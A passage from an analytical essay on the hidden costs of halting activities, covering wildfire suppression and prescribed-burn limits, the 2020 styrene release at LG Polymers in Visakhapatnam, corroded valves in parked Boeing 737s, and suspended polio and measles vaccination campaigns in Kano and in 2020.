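The researchers compared the bias with other causes. They found that an unsuppressed forest would need 102 years of drying, or 102 years of fuel accumulation, before its fires became as severe on average as those under maximum suppression. They conclude that over a human lifespan the bias has a larger effect than either fuel accumulation or climate change alone.

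The 102-year figure comes from a model and depends heavily on its assumptions. If fuel accumulates twice as fast as assumed, the figure is about 50 years. The comparison is also between the strongest possible suppression and none, on a uniform slope with uniform fuel.

More importantly, suppression bias makes the average fire more severe but does not increase the total damage. In the example above, the number of severe fires fell from 10 to 9. In the simulation, too, a crew can only make a fire smaller. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces the total area burned, so the fast doubling times start from a much lower level. Suppression bias therefore cannot by itself make a ban on mild fires worse than no ban. A ban can be worse only if the mild fires it prevents would have done some good, mainly by removing fuel. The model leaves out this benefit because it treats each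 fire as if no earlier one had burned. The researchers reasonably suspect that their results therefore understate the full effect of suppression.

### How much good a mild fire does

*Effect of recent prescribed burning and land management on wildfire burn severity* (Kelp, Burke and colleagues, 2025) examined land in California and elsewhere in the West that crews had burned between late 2018 and spring 2020 and that burned again in the extreme 2020 fire season. It used satellite images to compare this land with adjacent untreated land that burned in the same season. The treated land burned 16 percent less severely on average, according to Stanford's *Controlled burns shown to reduce wildfire intensity and smoke pollution* (2025). The reduction was 20 percent away from homes but only 8.5 percent near them, where agencies often thin the trees with machines because they worry about smoke and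 escaped fires.

In *The air pollution benefits of low-severity fire* (June 2026), Higuera-Mendieta and Burke used mild wildfires as a stand-in for prescribed burns, because California has done too little prescribed burning to study its effects on a large scale. They measured the severity of nearly all the California fires in a federal database from 2000 to 2021 and tracked what happened to the land afterwards. After a mild fire, the probability of a very severe one fell by 92 percent. Stanford's *Prescribed burns could cut California wildfire smoke by 10%* (2026) adds that the risk stayed lower for up to a decade, and that unburned land as far as 5 kilometres away got about half the benefit.

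The figures of 16 and 92 percent are compatible because Kelp and colleagues measured how severely land burned once a wildfire reached it, while Higuera-Mendieta and Burke measured the chance that land would suffer the worst kind of fire at all. The 92 percent may be somewhat too high as an estimate for prescribed burning, because mild wildfires tend to occur in places that favour mild fire, which is hard to correct for completely.

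The meta-analysis *Tamm review* (Davis, Peeler and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier studies of thinning, prescribed fire and earlier wildfires in the conifer forests of the western United States, and found effects between these two. Prescribed burning, with or without thinning, reduced the severity of later wildfires by 62 to 72 percent compared with untreated land. The average benefit of treatment fell by more than half after ten years. Kelp and colleagues also studied vegetation other than conifer forests, which may explain part of the gap between the results, as may different ways of measuring severity.

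Giant sequoias allow an unusually good comparison because national park crews have burned some groves since the 1960s, while nearby areas went more than a century without fire. After two large wildfires in 2020 and 2021, Dan Dixon and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, examined about 26,400 sequoias. According to SciTechDaily's *Fighting Fire With Fire Could Save Giant Sequoias*, a prescribed burn in the previous decade had cut a tree's odds of dying by about 77 percent.

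It is less clear whether burning protects whole regions or the houses in them. The most favourable evidence comes from a study of 285 western wildfires that reached land where the Forest Service had burned or cleared fuel. Frederik Strabo and colleagues estimated that the treatments reduced the area burned by 36 percent and avoided $3.73 of damage for every dollar spent, according to Grist's *How controlled burns can help save taxpayers billions* (2026). Calkin welcomed the study but called the value of such work "highly uncertain". He noted that treating federal land may do little about the most costly fires, which start near towns.

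Other results conflict. *Trends and Gaps in Prescribed Burning Research* describes two analyses of house losses from the same dataset. The first used only part of the data and found that burning gave slight protection, but the second used all of it and found that burning made crown fires and house losses more likely. Choi, Lagos and colleagues (2026), in *Landscape-level effectiveness of fuel treatments in a forest-dominated ecosystem*, also describe the earlier evidence on whole landscapes as mixed or inconclusive.

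### The fall in burning in 2025 and the loss of Teakettle

Prescribed burning had already dropped before the orders of April 2026. The Forest Service burned more than 1.6 million acres in both 2023 and 2024 but about 900,000 in 2025, according to NPR's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead*. The agency, which counts by fiscal year, reports a drop of 1 million acres. The shortfall occurred without a ban and was more than three times the largest backlog that the 2022 halt could have caused.

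The agency mainly blames wildfires, which kept its staff busy, and unsuitable conditions in the Southeast, where Hurricane Helene had left a lot of dead wood. Critics blame staff cuts. In the first half of 2025, 5,860 people left the agency, about 16 percent of its workforce. Schultz says he has since hired slightly more firefighters than the year before, but Scopa points out that losing one contracting officer can stop much of the work, because nobody else can issue the contracts. The hurricane cannot fully explain the decline, since burning also fell in several states it did not touch. The available figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

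Money is another obstacle. The Forest Service had promised $200 million in wildfire grants to 22 states and two tribes. By spring 2026 several states were still waiting, including Washington, whose state forester told NPR that new grant conditions on immigration and diversity conflicted with state law. A land trust there that had planned to burn 500 acres that spring had received nothing. But in April the government announced a plan to raise pay by 25 percent for firefighters who work on prescribed burns. By about May, the agency's tracker showed just over 1 million acres burned "so far this year". That may mean burning had begun to recover, unless the tracker counts from October.

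The Teakettle Experimental Forest shows the harm a delay can do. Scientists have studied its 3,200 acres in the Sierra Nevada since the 1930s. It had gone without a major wildfire since 1865, and beetles had killed many of its trees after a drought. In 2020 Matthew Hurteau, an ecologist who had worked there for two decades, began planning a prescribed burn with colleagues. They secured more than $5 million from California's fire agency. But the forest belongs to the Forest Service, which had to complete environmental reviews first, and five years later the burn still had not happened. In August 2025 lightning started the Garnet Fire nearby. It burned the whole experimental forest in one day and killed many of the old pines the prescribed burn was meant to protect.

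Hurteau told NPR that local Forest Service leaders had lacked the will to get the burn done. Staff at the national forest did not respond to NPR's questions. Evidence from the sequoia groves suggests the burn would probably have saved some of the trees. But Teakettle became news because it burned, and many other delayed burns presumably ended with no wildfire. If the chance of a severe fire was 2 percent a year, for example, a five-year delay carried a risk of about 10 percent. Most single delays would then end without a severe fire, but if officials delay hundreds of burns, they will lose some forests.

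### Where more fire would not help

The argument about fuel does not apply to chaparral, the dense shrubland that covers much of the Southern California coast. Chaparral is adapted to fire every 30 to 130 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The state's wildfire policy long overlooked SoCal. Now it's course correcting* (2025). People now start fires there so often that the shrubs cannot grow back and set seed, and flammable grasses take their place, so putting fires out protects the chaparral. Higuera-Mendieta and Burke found that the benefit of a mild fire in shrublands faded within four years, and that such a fire did not clearly reduce the risk of very severe fires.

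Burning off fuel also can't stop the climate from drying. In the simulation by Kreider and colleagues, burned area rises with dryness under every policy, even though the fuel stays constant. But *Extreme Weather Magnifies the Effects of Forest Structure on Wildfire* reports that fuel matters more in drier weather. In hot, dry and windy conditions, reducing the number of trees from 200 to 100 per hectare lowered the estimated chance of high-severity fire from 85 to 57 percent, compared with a drop from 66 to 47 percent in mild conditions. Prescribed fire seldom kills medium and large trees, so thinning a forest that much usually requires saws as well.

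Smoke is the main harm that prescribed burning does to people who live nearby. A prescribed burn emits about 17 percent of the fine particles that a wildfire on the same ground would, but the wildfire may never happen. Higuera-Mendieta and Burke simulated burning 500,000 acres of California conifer forest a year, starting in 2010. Smoke pollution rose by about 50 percent in the early years. As early as year four, total smoke pollution was lower than it would have been without the burning, and by the end of the decade it was about 10 percent lower.

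Officials also have personal reasons to put fires out. Nobody sues them for extinguishing a small fire that would have prevented a large one thirty years later. But if they light a fire or let one burn, Scopa says, "you own it and you own every bad thing that can happen". Dickie (2026) reports in *Are Multibillion-Dollar Wildfire Payouts Undermining Efforts to Make Forests Less Flammable?* that people who carry out prescribed burns risk costly lawsuits and rising insurance rates.

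### One bad summer or a permanent rule

In a summer like 2026, full suppression is easy to defend. It adds very little fuel, and with every crew in the country busy, a fire left to burn may escape control. The limits on prescribed burning probably do little harm too, if Interior's agencies burn as little in summer as the Forest Service does. They would do more harm if the restricted period extended into spring or autumn.

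But the same argument will apply next summer, and it will be slightly stronger because more fuel will have built up. Officials can make a sensible decision every year and still end up with a permanent ban. In dry conifer forests, the century of suppression probably did raise total risk. That judgement is uncertain, because there is no comparable forest without suppression and nobody knows how many towns the policy saved.

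Kreider and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, under which crews would suppress fires near houses and let mild ones burn in remote places where this is safe. Schultz described his policy as a response to "this time of the year, right now". A better test of whether it is temporary will be whether officials let a lightning fire burn in a remote forest during a cool, wet year with crews to spare.

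## Maintenance interrupted by the 2020 lockdowns: a chemical plant and stored aircraft

A tank of chemicals can become dangerous in weeks, as happened in India during the Covid-19 lockdown of 2020. The lockdown began on 25 March and closed most factories, including a polystyrene plant in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the state of Andhra Pradesh. The plant belonged to LG Polymers, a subsidiary of the South Korean company LG Chem. Before dawn on 7 May, the day the company planned to restart the plant, one of its tanks released a cloud of styrene vapour that drifted into nearby villages while people slept.

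The authorities had let a maintenance crew work at the plant for nearly all of the closure, so the case is a test of whether exempting maintenance is enough to stop a danger from growing.

### Why stored styrene needs attention

Styrene is a colourless liquid that factories make into polystyrene by linking its molecules into long chains. This reaction, called polymerisation, also happens slowly in storage tanks. It gives off heat, which speeds it up. Above about 65°C it becomes a *runaway reaction*, producing heat faster than the tank can lose it. At 145°C the styrene boils, and the vapour escapes through the vents or bursts the tank.

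Operators hold the reaction back by chilling the styrene, preferably to below 20°C, and keeping a little inhibitor in it. The usual inhibitor, TBC, works with dissolved oxygen to neutralise the reactive molecules that start new chains. TBC is used up over time, and faster in warm liquid, so staff have to measure it, top it up and keep the tank mixed even when the factory isn't making anything.

The state government appointed a committee to investigate the release. In its report, the High-Power Committee's *The Styrene Vapour Release Accident at M/s LG Polymers India Pvt. Ltd* (2020), it used a published equation to estimate how many days the inhibitor lasts:

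| TBC in the styrene (parts per million) | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C | 35°C | 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97 | 47 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 323 | 157 | 78 | 40 | 21 |
| 15 | 549 | 267 | 133 | 67 | 35 |

Each 5°C of warming roughly halves the storage time. The committee also quotes shorter times from the technical literature. By those figures, styrene with 12 to 15 parts per million (ppm) of TBC and plenty of oxygen keeps for five to six months at 16°C and one to two months at 29°C. With little oxygen, it keeps for only four or five days at 29°C. The lockdown had kept the plant shut for about six weeks when the tank failed. By either set of figures, cool styrene with enough oxygen would have kept for longer than that.

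The hazard rate in such a tank stays close to zero while the inhibitor lasts but can rise sharply within days once it runs out, whereas in the chimney model the danger grows steadily. A six-week stoppage may therefore cause a disaster even though a three-week one would have done no harm.

### What went wrong in tank M6

The tank that failed, M6, held 1,937 tonnes of styrene. It dated from the 1960s, when the plant's previous owners used it for molasses. Its roof beams were inside the tank, where styrene vapour condensed without any inhibitor and hardened into plastic stalactites. The company had last cleaned the tank in 2015, although one styrene producer's guide recommends cleaning every two years.

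Late in 2019, a float inside the tank got stuck in the stalactites. The float held up a pipe that returned chilled styrene just below the surface. Cold styrene is denser than warm styrene, so it sank and mixed the contents. The company replaced this pipe with a fixed one that released the chilled styrene 30 centimetres above the floor, without telling the regulators. From then on, the cold styrene stayed at the bottom with the warm styrene above it.

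The tank was 12 metres high and its only thermometer was 70 centimetres from the floor. After the pipe change, the readings fell from 22–30°C to 17–22°C, so the tank appeared to have become safer. The committee estimated from a neighbouring tank that the temperature at the top was about 35°C, while its technical advisers calculated 42°C. Staff also ran the chiller only during the day, from 08:00 to 17:00, and on 6 May they switched it off at 15:45.

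Staff also took nearly all their samples from the bottom, where the TBC stayed at a reassuring 15 ppm. They sampled about once every four days. The misplaced thermometer made this look nearly adequate too, because the guidelines recommend testing styrene two or three times a week at 17°C. Above 25°C, they call for daily tests.

The samples still clearly showed polymer building up. From January to March, the polymer content never exceeded 26 ppm. At the bottom of the tank, it reached 34 ppm on 4 April and stayed between 40 and 48 ppm for most of the month. The only sample staff took from the top during the lockdown, on 25 April, contained 252 ppm. By 2 May even the bottom contained 437 ppm. The managers treated polymer as a quality issue, because it affects the product's colour, and did nothing. They told the committee that their limit was 1,000 ppm, and later said it was 500 ppm. The committee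 suggested a limit of about 50 ppm, which would have given them 12 days' warning.

A security camera recorded vapour leaving the tank at 02:42 on 7 May, when the thermometer still read about 17°C. By 03:04 a dense cloud covered the site. Workers could have set off a siren from any of 36 points in the plant, but nobody did. Residents, not the company, alerted the police, according to *India's National Green Tribunal identifies LG's disregard for safety*, a summary by IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals. Engineers began adding emergency inhibitors at 05:15, but the temperature kept rising and reached 154°C that night. More than 800 tonnes of styrene escaped.

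The High-Power Committee counted 12 deaths and 585 people treated in hospital. It also reported that police had held inquests on 15 bodies, so the final toll may be higher.

### Whether the lockdown was to blame

LG Polymers blamed long storage during the lockdown. It first said that stagnation and changes in temperature could have caused the release, Argus Media reported. Investigators mostly blamed the company.

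The company foresaw some danger from the large amount of styrene in storage, and on 23 March it asked the district authorities to let it run part of the plant with a skeleton staff. The authorities refused because polystyrene was not on the state's list of 25 essential industries. The company then asked for passes for 60 maintenance workers, and on 28 March it got 45, or 15 for each shift. The High-Power Committee criticized the managers for not appealing to anyone higher up and for running an idle plant by the rules for a working one.

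The committee's list of about twenty failures holds management responsible, alone or with employees, for all but one. For the item about the lockdown and the long storage, the committee left the responsible party blank. It had some reason to be hard on the company, since a state official led it and the state's district administration had refused the request. But it also recorded failures by the state, including that factory inspectors had skipped the plant in 2017 and 2018.

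A second committee, led by a retired High Court judge, investigated for the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court. It found "gross human failure" by the company, according to Business Today, but gave the lockdown a larger role in its explanation. According to India Environment Portal's *Report on LG Polymer styrene gas leak* (2020), the committee identified the root cause as LG Polymers' and its parent company's lack of experience with full tanks left idle for weeks. The National Green Tribunal's *Gas Leak at LG Polymers Chemical Plant in RR Venkatapuram Village* (2020) records that the state's factories directorate likewise concluded that the managers had failed to understand how the lockdown affected the stored styrene. On this view, the lockdown created a new situation that a competent operator would have handled.

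The company's other tanks support this view. LG Polymers kept styrene in four large tanks, all idle during the lockdown, but only M6 had a runaway reaction. Two of the others were at the port and had no refrigeration. The firm that ran them circulated the styrene daily to keep it mixed, and LG Polymers had sent inhibitor for them just before the lockdown. LG Polymers could have circulated the styrene in M6 in much the same way with the staff it was allowed.

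Conditions in the fourth tank, M5, suggest that the lockdown was not harmless. M5 was nearly new and had three thermometers, which showed about 10°C at the bottom and 31°C at the top on 6 May. The styrene at 31°C was already near the storage limit of one to two months given in the literature. After the accident, workers also had to add inhibitor to three other tanks at the plant, according to India Environment Portal's *Affidavit filed by MoEF&CC on gas leak at LG Polymers* (2020). This may have been only a precaution, but it suggests that M6 was not the only tank unfit for a long wait. Within two weeks, two ships had carried about 13,000 tonnes of the company's remaining styrene to South Korea.

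But M6 would probably not have failed that spring if the factory had been running. At full capacity the plant made about 415 tonnes of polystyrene a day, enough to use up the contents of M6 in about five days. The company had not added inhibitor to the tank for ten years, and relied on the inhibitor already in the styrene when it arrived. This had worked because the styrene rarely stayed in the tank long. Making plastic therefore also protected the tank, until the lockdown stopped production.

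LG Polymers sent its last 48 kilograms of TBC to the port on 22 March. It ordered another 100 kilograms in April, but the lockdown restrictions prevented delivery. The committee thought this made little difference because the company never topped up its tanks anyway. That is probably right, but the company must have had some reason to order more. Even 48 kilograms would have added about 25 ppm to M6 if staff had been able to mix it in, more than doubling the TBC concentration.

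So the release needed both a badly run tank and a long stoppage. The faults in the tank were much easier to foresee and fix, and the company had created most of them before the lockdown, so the investigators were right to put most of the blame on management. Their account of the timing is less convincing. The state committee worked backwards from the 44 days the plant had been idle to the temperatures and inhibitor levels that would explain that timing, and treated the result as confirmation of its earlier estimates. But polymer levels had jumped by 25 April, well before the 44 days were up. A temperature of 42°C fits that date better, since the equation gives about four weeks at that temperature for styrene with 15 ppm of inhibitor.

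Refusing to let this factory run was probably a mistake, though one factory cannot show whether the Indian lockdown did more good than harm. The state chose which industries could operate by how much the public needed their products, without considering how dangerous it was to stop them. A skeleton staff large enough to use up some of the styrene would presumably have added little to the spread of the virus. The officials had no way of knowing how bad the tank was, and the company had described its request as a precaution for styrene in general. But they could have asked the company to show how it would keep each tank safe for a month without production, and preparing an answer might have led the managers to notice that they had no plan.

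### Restart guidance that came too late

Restarting the plant does not appear to have caused the accident, because the polymer had been building up for weeks and production had not begun when the vapour escaped. The state let most factories reopen from 4 May, and LG Polymers spent the next three days cleaning and disinfecting. On 6 May it test-ran a boiler. Waiting longer to restart would only have given the reaction more time.

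The company skipped the *pre-startup safety review*, a standard check for anything that has changed since the plant last ran. A review on 4 May that took the laboratory's figures seriously would have found the problem. It is less certain that staff could still have stopped the reaction by then, because they had no TBC in stock and no good way to mix it in.

On the night of 9 May, two days after the release, the National Disaster Management Authority told factories to treat their first week back as a test run and not to aim for high production, according to The Business Standard's *India issues guidelines for post-lockdown factory restarts after fatal gas leak*. This guidance addresses the pressure to catch up that Forest Service crews described after their own stoppages, and it is sensible for a factory whose machines have gone stiff or whose workers are out of practice. It would not have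 prevented the release from M6, which needed attention in April. Some factories still had time to use the guidance, because the lockdown had been extended to 17 May, as Scroll.in's *Covid-19* notes.

The release at Visakhapatnam shows more about the danger of leaving a plant idle than about the danger of restarting it. It does not show that restarts were unusually dangerous across Indian industry in 2020. Showing that would require comparing a count of accidents at reopening factories with a count from an ordinary year.

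### Valves that corroded in parked aircraft

Airlines had a similar problem that summer and handled it much better. They had parked thousands of aircraft because travel restrictions and fear of infection left them with few passengers. In July 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issued an emergency directive covering about 2,000 US-registered aircraft, all older models of the Boeing 737.

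The fault was in a valve that controls the flow of compressed air taken from the engine. In a parked aircraft, the inside of the valve could corrode. The valve might then open normally at take-off but stick open when the pilot reduced power to descend. The engine could stall and fail to restart. If this happened to both engines, the aircraft would lose all engine power. The directive required airlines to inspect the valves on any of these aircraft that had been parked for seven days or more, and to replace any valves that did not move properly, before the aircraft flew again.

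The FAA acted after four reports of single-engine shutdowns caused by a fault that inspection had not detected. Because each aircraft still had a working engine, the regulator could learn of the fault before it killed anyone, and airlines could then check every other parked 737 for it. LG Polymers had no such backup for its single thermometer, and its managers kept the warning in their own laboratory records.

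In both cases, normal operation had been preventing a fault, though nobody had thought of this as a reason to keep operating. Regular flights kept the aircraft's valves moving, and production kept styrene moving through the plant. Corrosion and polymerisation continue after an order to stop work, so somebody has to work out in advance how each piece of equipment will change while it is idle. When the airlines restarted, they had the advantage of carrying few passengers, so they were under little pressure to return every aircraft to service at once, and a day spent inspecting a valve cost them very little.

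## Vaccination campaigns suspended: Kano in 2003 and the world in 2020

The antibodies that babies get from their mothers wear off within about a year, and after that an unvaccinated child can catch measles or polio. The number of children at risk therefore grows whenever vaccination stops. In 2003 the Nigerian state of Kano stopped vaccinating children against polio because its leaders doubted that the vaccine was safe. In 2020 international health agencies advised every country to suspend mass vaccination campaigns for fear of spreading Covid-19. The halt in Kano protected nobody, but the one in 2020 is much harder to judge.

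### How unvaccinated children add up

The hazard stock here is the share of people who are *susceptible*, meaning not immune. How large it can safely get depends on R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share s of the population is susceptible, one case infects about R0 × s people. The disease dies out when that number is below 1 and cases multiply when it is above 1, so an outbreak becomes possible once s passes 1/R0.

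Measles has an R0 of 12 to 18, according to *Post-Measles Complications and Mortality in Children under Five Years*. At an R0 of 15, an outbreak can grow once more than 1/15 of the population, or 6.7 percent, is susceptible. Suppose that 4 percent is susceptible and that births add another 3 percent each year. If all vaccination stops, the susceptible share passes the threshold after about 11 months. After two years it is 10 percent, and one case infects 1.5 other people on average. For a less infectious disease with an R0 of 5, the threshold is 20 percent, which the susceptible share would take more than five years to reach at the same birth rate.

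The hazard has a threshold, as it did with the styrene at Visakhapatnam, so six months without vaccination might cause no outbreak, while eighteen months could cause a large one. Unvaccinated children also tend to live near each other, so measles can break out in one district while the national share is still below the threshold.

Few countries vaccinate every child, even in a good year. If clinics reach 80 percent of children and every dose works, the other 20 percent add 0.6 percentage points a year to the susceptible share, so it rises from 4 to 6.7 percent in about four and a half years. Many poorer countries therefore run a mass campaign every few years to vaccinate all the children in an age group within days or weeks. Closing the clinics makes the susceptible share grow five times as fast as usual. Delaying a campaign only prolongs the usual growth, so it should do less harm, unless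 the campaign was already overdue.

### The polio vaccine boycott in Kano

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) is a partnership that includes the World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF and national governments. Between 1988 and 2001, it helped reduce polio from more than 350,000 cases a year to just under 500. Its main tool was an oral vaccine made from live, weakened virus.

In July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a physician in Kano who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, called for a halt to this vaccine. He claimed to have evidence that it contained anti-fertility substances. Rumours also held that it spread HIV. Five northern states suspended the vaccine, as Ghinai, Willott and colleagues (2013), in *Listening to the rumours*, describe. Four of them resumed within a few months, but Kano held out for about a year. (Other accounts differ slightly. Jegede (2007), in *What Led to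 the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?*, counts three states, and *Implications of conflict on vaccination in the Sahel region* gives the length as 11 months.)

The claim about fertility was false, but people in Kano had reasons to distrust foreign medicine. During a meningitis outbreak in 1996, the American company Pfizer had tested a drug on children there, allegedly without a licence or informed consent, and several died. A court case over the drug trial began in April 2003, a month after the invasion of Iraq, which many northern Nigerians saw as part of a war on Muslims. The health service was also so poor that only 4 percent of children in northern Nigeria received all their routine vaccines. Parents wondered why strangers kept coming to the door with free polio drops when their children were dying of other things.

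One objection was medically sound. The live vaccine very occasionally causes paralysis, and many countries without polio had switched to a more expensive vaccine made from killed virus. The Emir of Dutse asked why Nigerian children should get a vaccine that was not good enough for American ones. The danger from polio itself was far greater in Nigeria, but this was hard to explain to people who already suspected a plot.

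In 2015 Kenya's Catholic bishops called for a boycott of the polio vaccine, claiming, as in Kano, that it contained anti-fertility agents, but the boycott failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio* attributes the difference in outcome partly to the Pfizer trial and to northern Nigerians' low use of modern health services.

Kano's governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, defended the halt by saying that losing up to ten children to polio was a lesser evil than making hundreds of thousands of girls infertile. Both estimates were wrong, since the vaccine did not threaten fertility and Nigeria's polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006. Nigerian strains spread across Africa and beyond, and GPEI spent more than $500 million fighting the resulting outbreaks.

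The boycott does not explain all of those cases. The 2006 figure comes two years after Kano resumed vaccination, and some families kept refusing the vaccine. Northern Nigeria had so little routine vaccination that many children would have been susceptible anyway. But the region also depended unusually heavily on the campaigns that the boycott stopped, and a child who missed the vaccine in 2003 was still susceptible in 2006 unless vaccinated since. The boycott was probably a major cause of the rise, though nobody can say what share it accounts for.

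Testing the vaccine did not settle the dispute. The federal government set up a committee to test it but left out Ahmed's council, which then rejected the committee's work. Separate teams eventually tested the vaccine in South Africa, India and Indonesia. The federal government declared it safe, but Haruna Kaita, a pharmacy professor who led the tests in India, reported traces of oestrogen in it. GPEI blamed impurities in the water used for the test and said that even the amount he reported would not affect health.

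Vaccination resumed in Kano once its leaders could agree to it without losing face. David Heymann, the WHO director-general's representative for polio, broke with the practice of dealing only with federal governments and approached Shekarau directly. The Sultan of Sokoto, the highest-ranking traditional leader in the north, declared the vaccine safe in March 2004. Officials also let northern politicians buy vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, and Shekarau had his daughter vaccinated in public.

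A halt "until the vaccine is proved safe" can last indefinitely if the two sides do not accept the same proof. Kano could probably have switched to Indonesian vaccine within weeks of Ahmed's speech if both sides had treated the dispute as a matter of trust from the start.

Nigeria took much longer to eliminate wild polio. It was one of three countries where the virus was still endemic in 2014, and the virus turned up there again in August 2016, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. By then the main obstacle was an insurgency that kept vaccinators out of parts of the north, so we can't fairly blame the boycott for the whole delay.

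### The advice to suspend campaigns in 2020

On 24 March 2020 GPEI's leaders called on all countries to postpone polio campaigns. Door-to-door teams could have caught Covid-19 and infected families, and GPEI wanted its tens of thousands of workers to help respond to the pandemic. "We have no choice," its head, Michel Zaffran, said in Pulitzer Center's *‘We Have No Choice.’ Pandemic Forces Polio Eradication Group to Halt Campaigns* (2020). GPEI admitted in its *Call to action to support COVID-19 response* (2020) that more children might be paralysed as a result.

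Two days later WHO gave similar advice for all diseases in its *Guiding principles for immunization activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). It told countries to suspend mass campaigns temporarily and to reconsider the suspension at regular intervals. It also warned that even brief disruptions to immunization leave more people susceptible and make outbreaks, particularly of measles, more likely.

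WHO therefore included exemptions. Clinics were to keep vaccinating children wherever they safely could, and staff were to keep watching for outbreaks. If one began, the country would weigh the dangers of waiting against those of an immediate campaign. Countries were also free to ignore the advice.

GPEI at first asked countries to delay their responses to polio outbreaks until 1 June and preventive campaigns until the second half of the year. On 21 May, in *Polio Eradication in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), it reported that polio was spreading further. It told countries with polio to restart campaigns as soon as they safely could, and polio-free countries to keep waiting. That month WHO published a framework for deciding which campaigns to restart, and in November it replaced its March guidance with *Immunization as an essential health service* (2020).

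By May 2020, 27 countries had suspended measles campaigns and 38 had suspended polio campaigns, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVID-19: Impacts*. *COVID-19 related disruption and resilience in immunisation activities in LMICs* reports, using WHO's tracker, that 57 percent of planned vaccination campaigns were on hold or cancelled because of the pandemic that month. The share fell to 26 percent by December, after many campaigns restarted from July onwards, and to 16 percent by December 2021. By then, countries had reinstated 59 percent of the campaigns that the pandemic had disrupted since March 2020.

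*Rethinking public health campaigns in the COVID-19 era* reports that the disruption left at least 228 million children in more than 50 countries at risk of diseases such as measles, yellow fever and polio. That figure probably overstates how many were unprotected, because campaigns offer a dose to every child in an age group and many of those children are already immune.

Routine vaccination also fell, although WHO had exempted it and no country decided to stop it. Parents were afraid to visit clinics, travel was difficult, and health workers were short of protective equipment. The number of children who had received no routine vaccines peaked at 18.6 million in 2021, and in 2023 it was still 989,000 higher than in 2019, according to *Global, regional, and national trends in routine childhood vaccination coverage*. But the effect varied widely among the studies of poorer countries reviewed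 in *Measles Vaccine Coverage and Disease Outbreaks*, from a 28 percent fall to a 35 percent rise in the rate of first-dose measles vaccination.

### Whether clinics should have stayed open

WHO's exemption for clinics made sense only if children's visits prevented more deaths than they caused. In *Routine childhood immunisation during the COVID-19 pandemic in Africa*, Abbas, Procter and colleagues (2020) compared the two for all 54 African countries over six months. They assumed that a child or carer might catch the coronavirus from a vaccinator or on the journey, and that the whole household would then catch it.

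In their first scenario, children who missed their vaccines never caught up, and until the age of five they faced the same risks as children in an unvaccinated population. Keeping clinics open would then prevent about 702,000 child deaths and cause about 8,300 deaths from Covid-19, or 84 deaths prevented for each one caused (95 percent uncertainty range 14 to 267). About 7,300 of the Covid-19 deaths would be among people over 60, and about eight among the vaccinated children. In Graham and Wiener's terms, closing the clinics would have been a risk transformation, because it would have protected grandparents from one disease by exposing children to others.

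The researchers acknowledge that the first scenario exaggerates the harm of closing clinics, so they also built one meant to understate it. The second scenario counts only measles deaths and assumes that a campaign reaches the missed children as soon as the six months end. In a country where clinics normally reach 80 percent of children, measles breaks out about every four years. Six months without any vaccination adds as many susceptible children as 30 normal months, which shortens the interval to two years. The chance that an outbreak starts during a given six months is then 25 percent. The researchers halved this to 12.5 percent because physical distancing would also slow measles.

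On these assumptions, keeping clinics open would prevent three deaths for each one it caused, with a range of 0 to 10. The estimated ratio was below one in Tunisia, Eswatini, Morocco and Egypt, where measles vaccination prevents fewer deaths. The case for keeping them open was therefore strong but not certain everywhere.

The study leaves out Covid-19 deaths from infections among clinic staff and from spread beyond the household. Its funders, Gavi and the Gates Foundation, pay for vaccination in poor countries and helped design the study and write it up. That is a reason for some caution, though the second scenario is about as unfavourable to vaccination as it could reasonably be.

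### How much harm a delayed campaign does

In *Impact of COVID-19-related disruptions to measles, meningococcal A, and yellow fever vaccination*, Gaythorpe, Abbas and colleagues (2021) examined the suspended campaigns as well as the clinics. They used seven models of three diseases in ten countries in Africa and Asia. For each country they simulated the years 2020 to 2030 under four scenarios: no disruption, clinics reaching only half the usual number of children in 2020, the 2020 campaigns postponed to 2021, and both disruptions together. The table gives the average number of extra deaths per 100,000 people in the models of measles and yellow fever. A minus sign means fewer deaths than with no disruption.

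| Disease and model | Clinics at half coverage | Campaigns a year late | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, DynaMICE | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Measles, IDM (Ethiopia and Nigeria only) | 1.19 | 0.12 | 1.31 |
| Measles, Penn State | 0.05 | -0.01 | 0.02 |
| Yellow fever, Imperial | 0.15 | -0.06 | 0.09 |
| Yellow fever, Notre Dame | 0.08 | -0.01 | 0.05 |

In all five of these models, half coverage at clinics did more harm than a late campaign, as the number of susceptible children would suggest. For meningitis A, no scenario added more than 0.01 deaths per 100,000, because large campaigns between 2010 and 2014 had already protected almost everyone up to the age of 29.

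A late campaign can even reduce deaths in a model. The population is growing, so a campaign that reaches the same percentage of children a year later reaches more of them. It may also fall closer to the next outbreak, as in South Sudan, where a delay prevented a 2022 measles outbreak in two models. The researchers warn against reading this as advice to wait. Their yellow fever models do not account for sudden outbreaks, and yellow fever deaths rose in the short term until the postponed campaigns took place.

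The measles models disagree so much that the individual numbers deserve little weight. In DynaMICE, both disruptions together caused fewer deaths than either one alone. This is unlikely to hold in general and probably reflects the timing of campaigns and outbreaks in the simulation. The models agree more on which countries were vulnerable. In Kenya, where many children had already had a first dose, the disruption did not make outbreaks more likely. In Ethiopia and Nigeria, a one-year delay could have led to large outbreaks.

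Neither country waited that long. Ethiopia held its measles campaign three months late. In October 2020, Nigeria vaccinated in the states of Kogi and Niger, where a second delay would have been most dangerous because campaigns were already overdue from 2019 for other reasons.

The models also leave out distancing, which reduced the chance that measles would reach a susceptible group. Measles is much more infectious than the early coronavirus, so measures designed for Covid-19 might not have stopped it. Where they did, the children in those groups were still susceptible when the restrictions ended.

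### Polio after the pause

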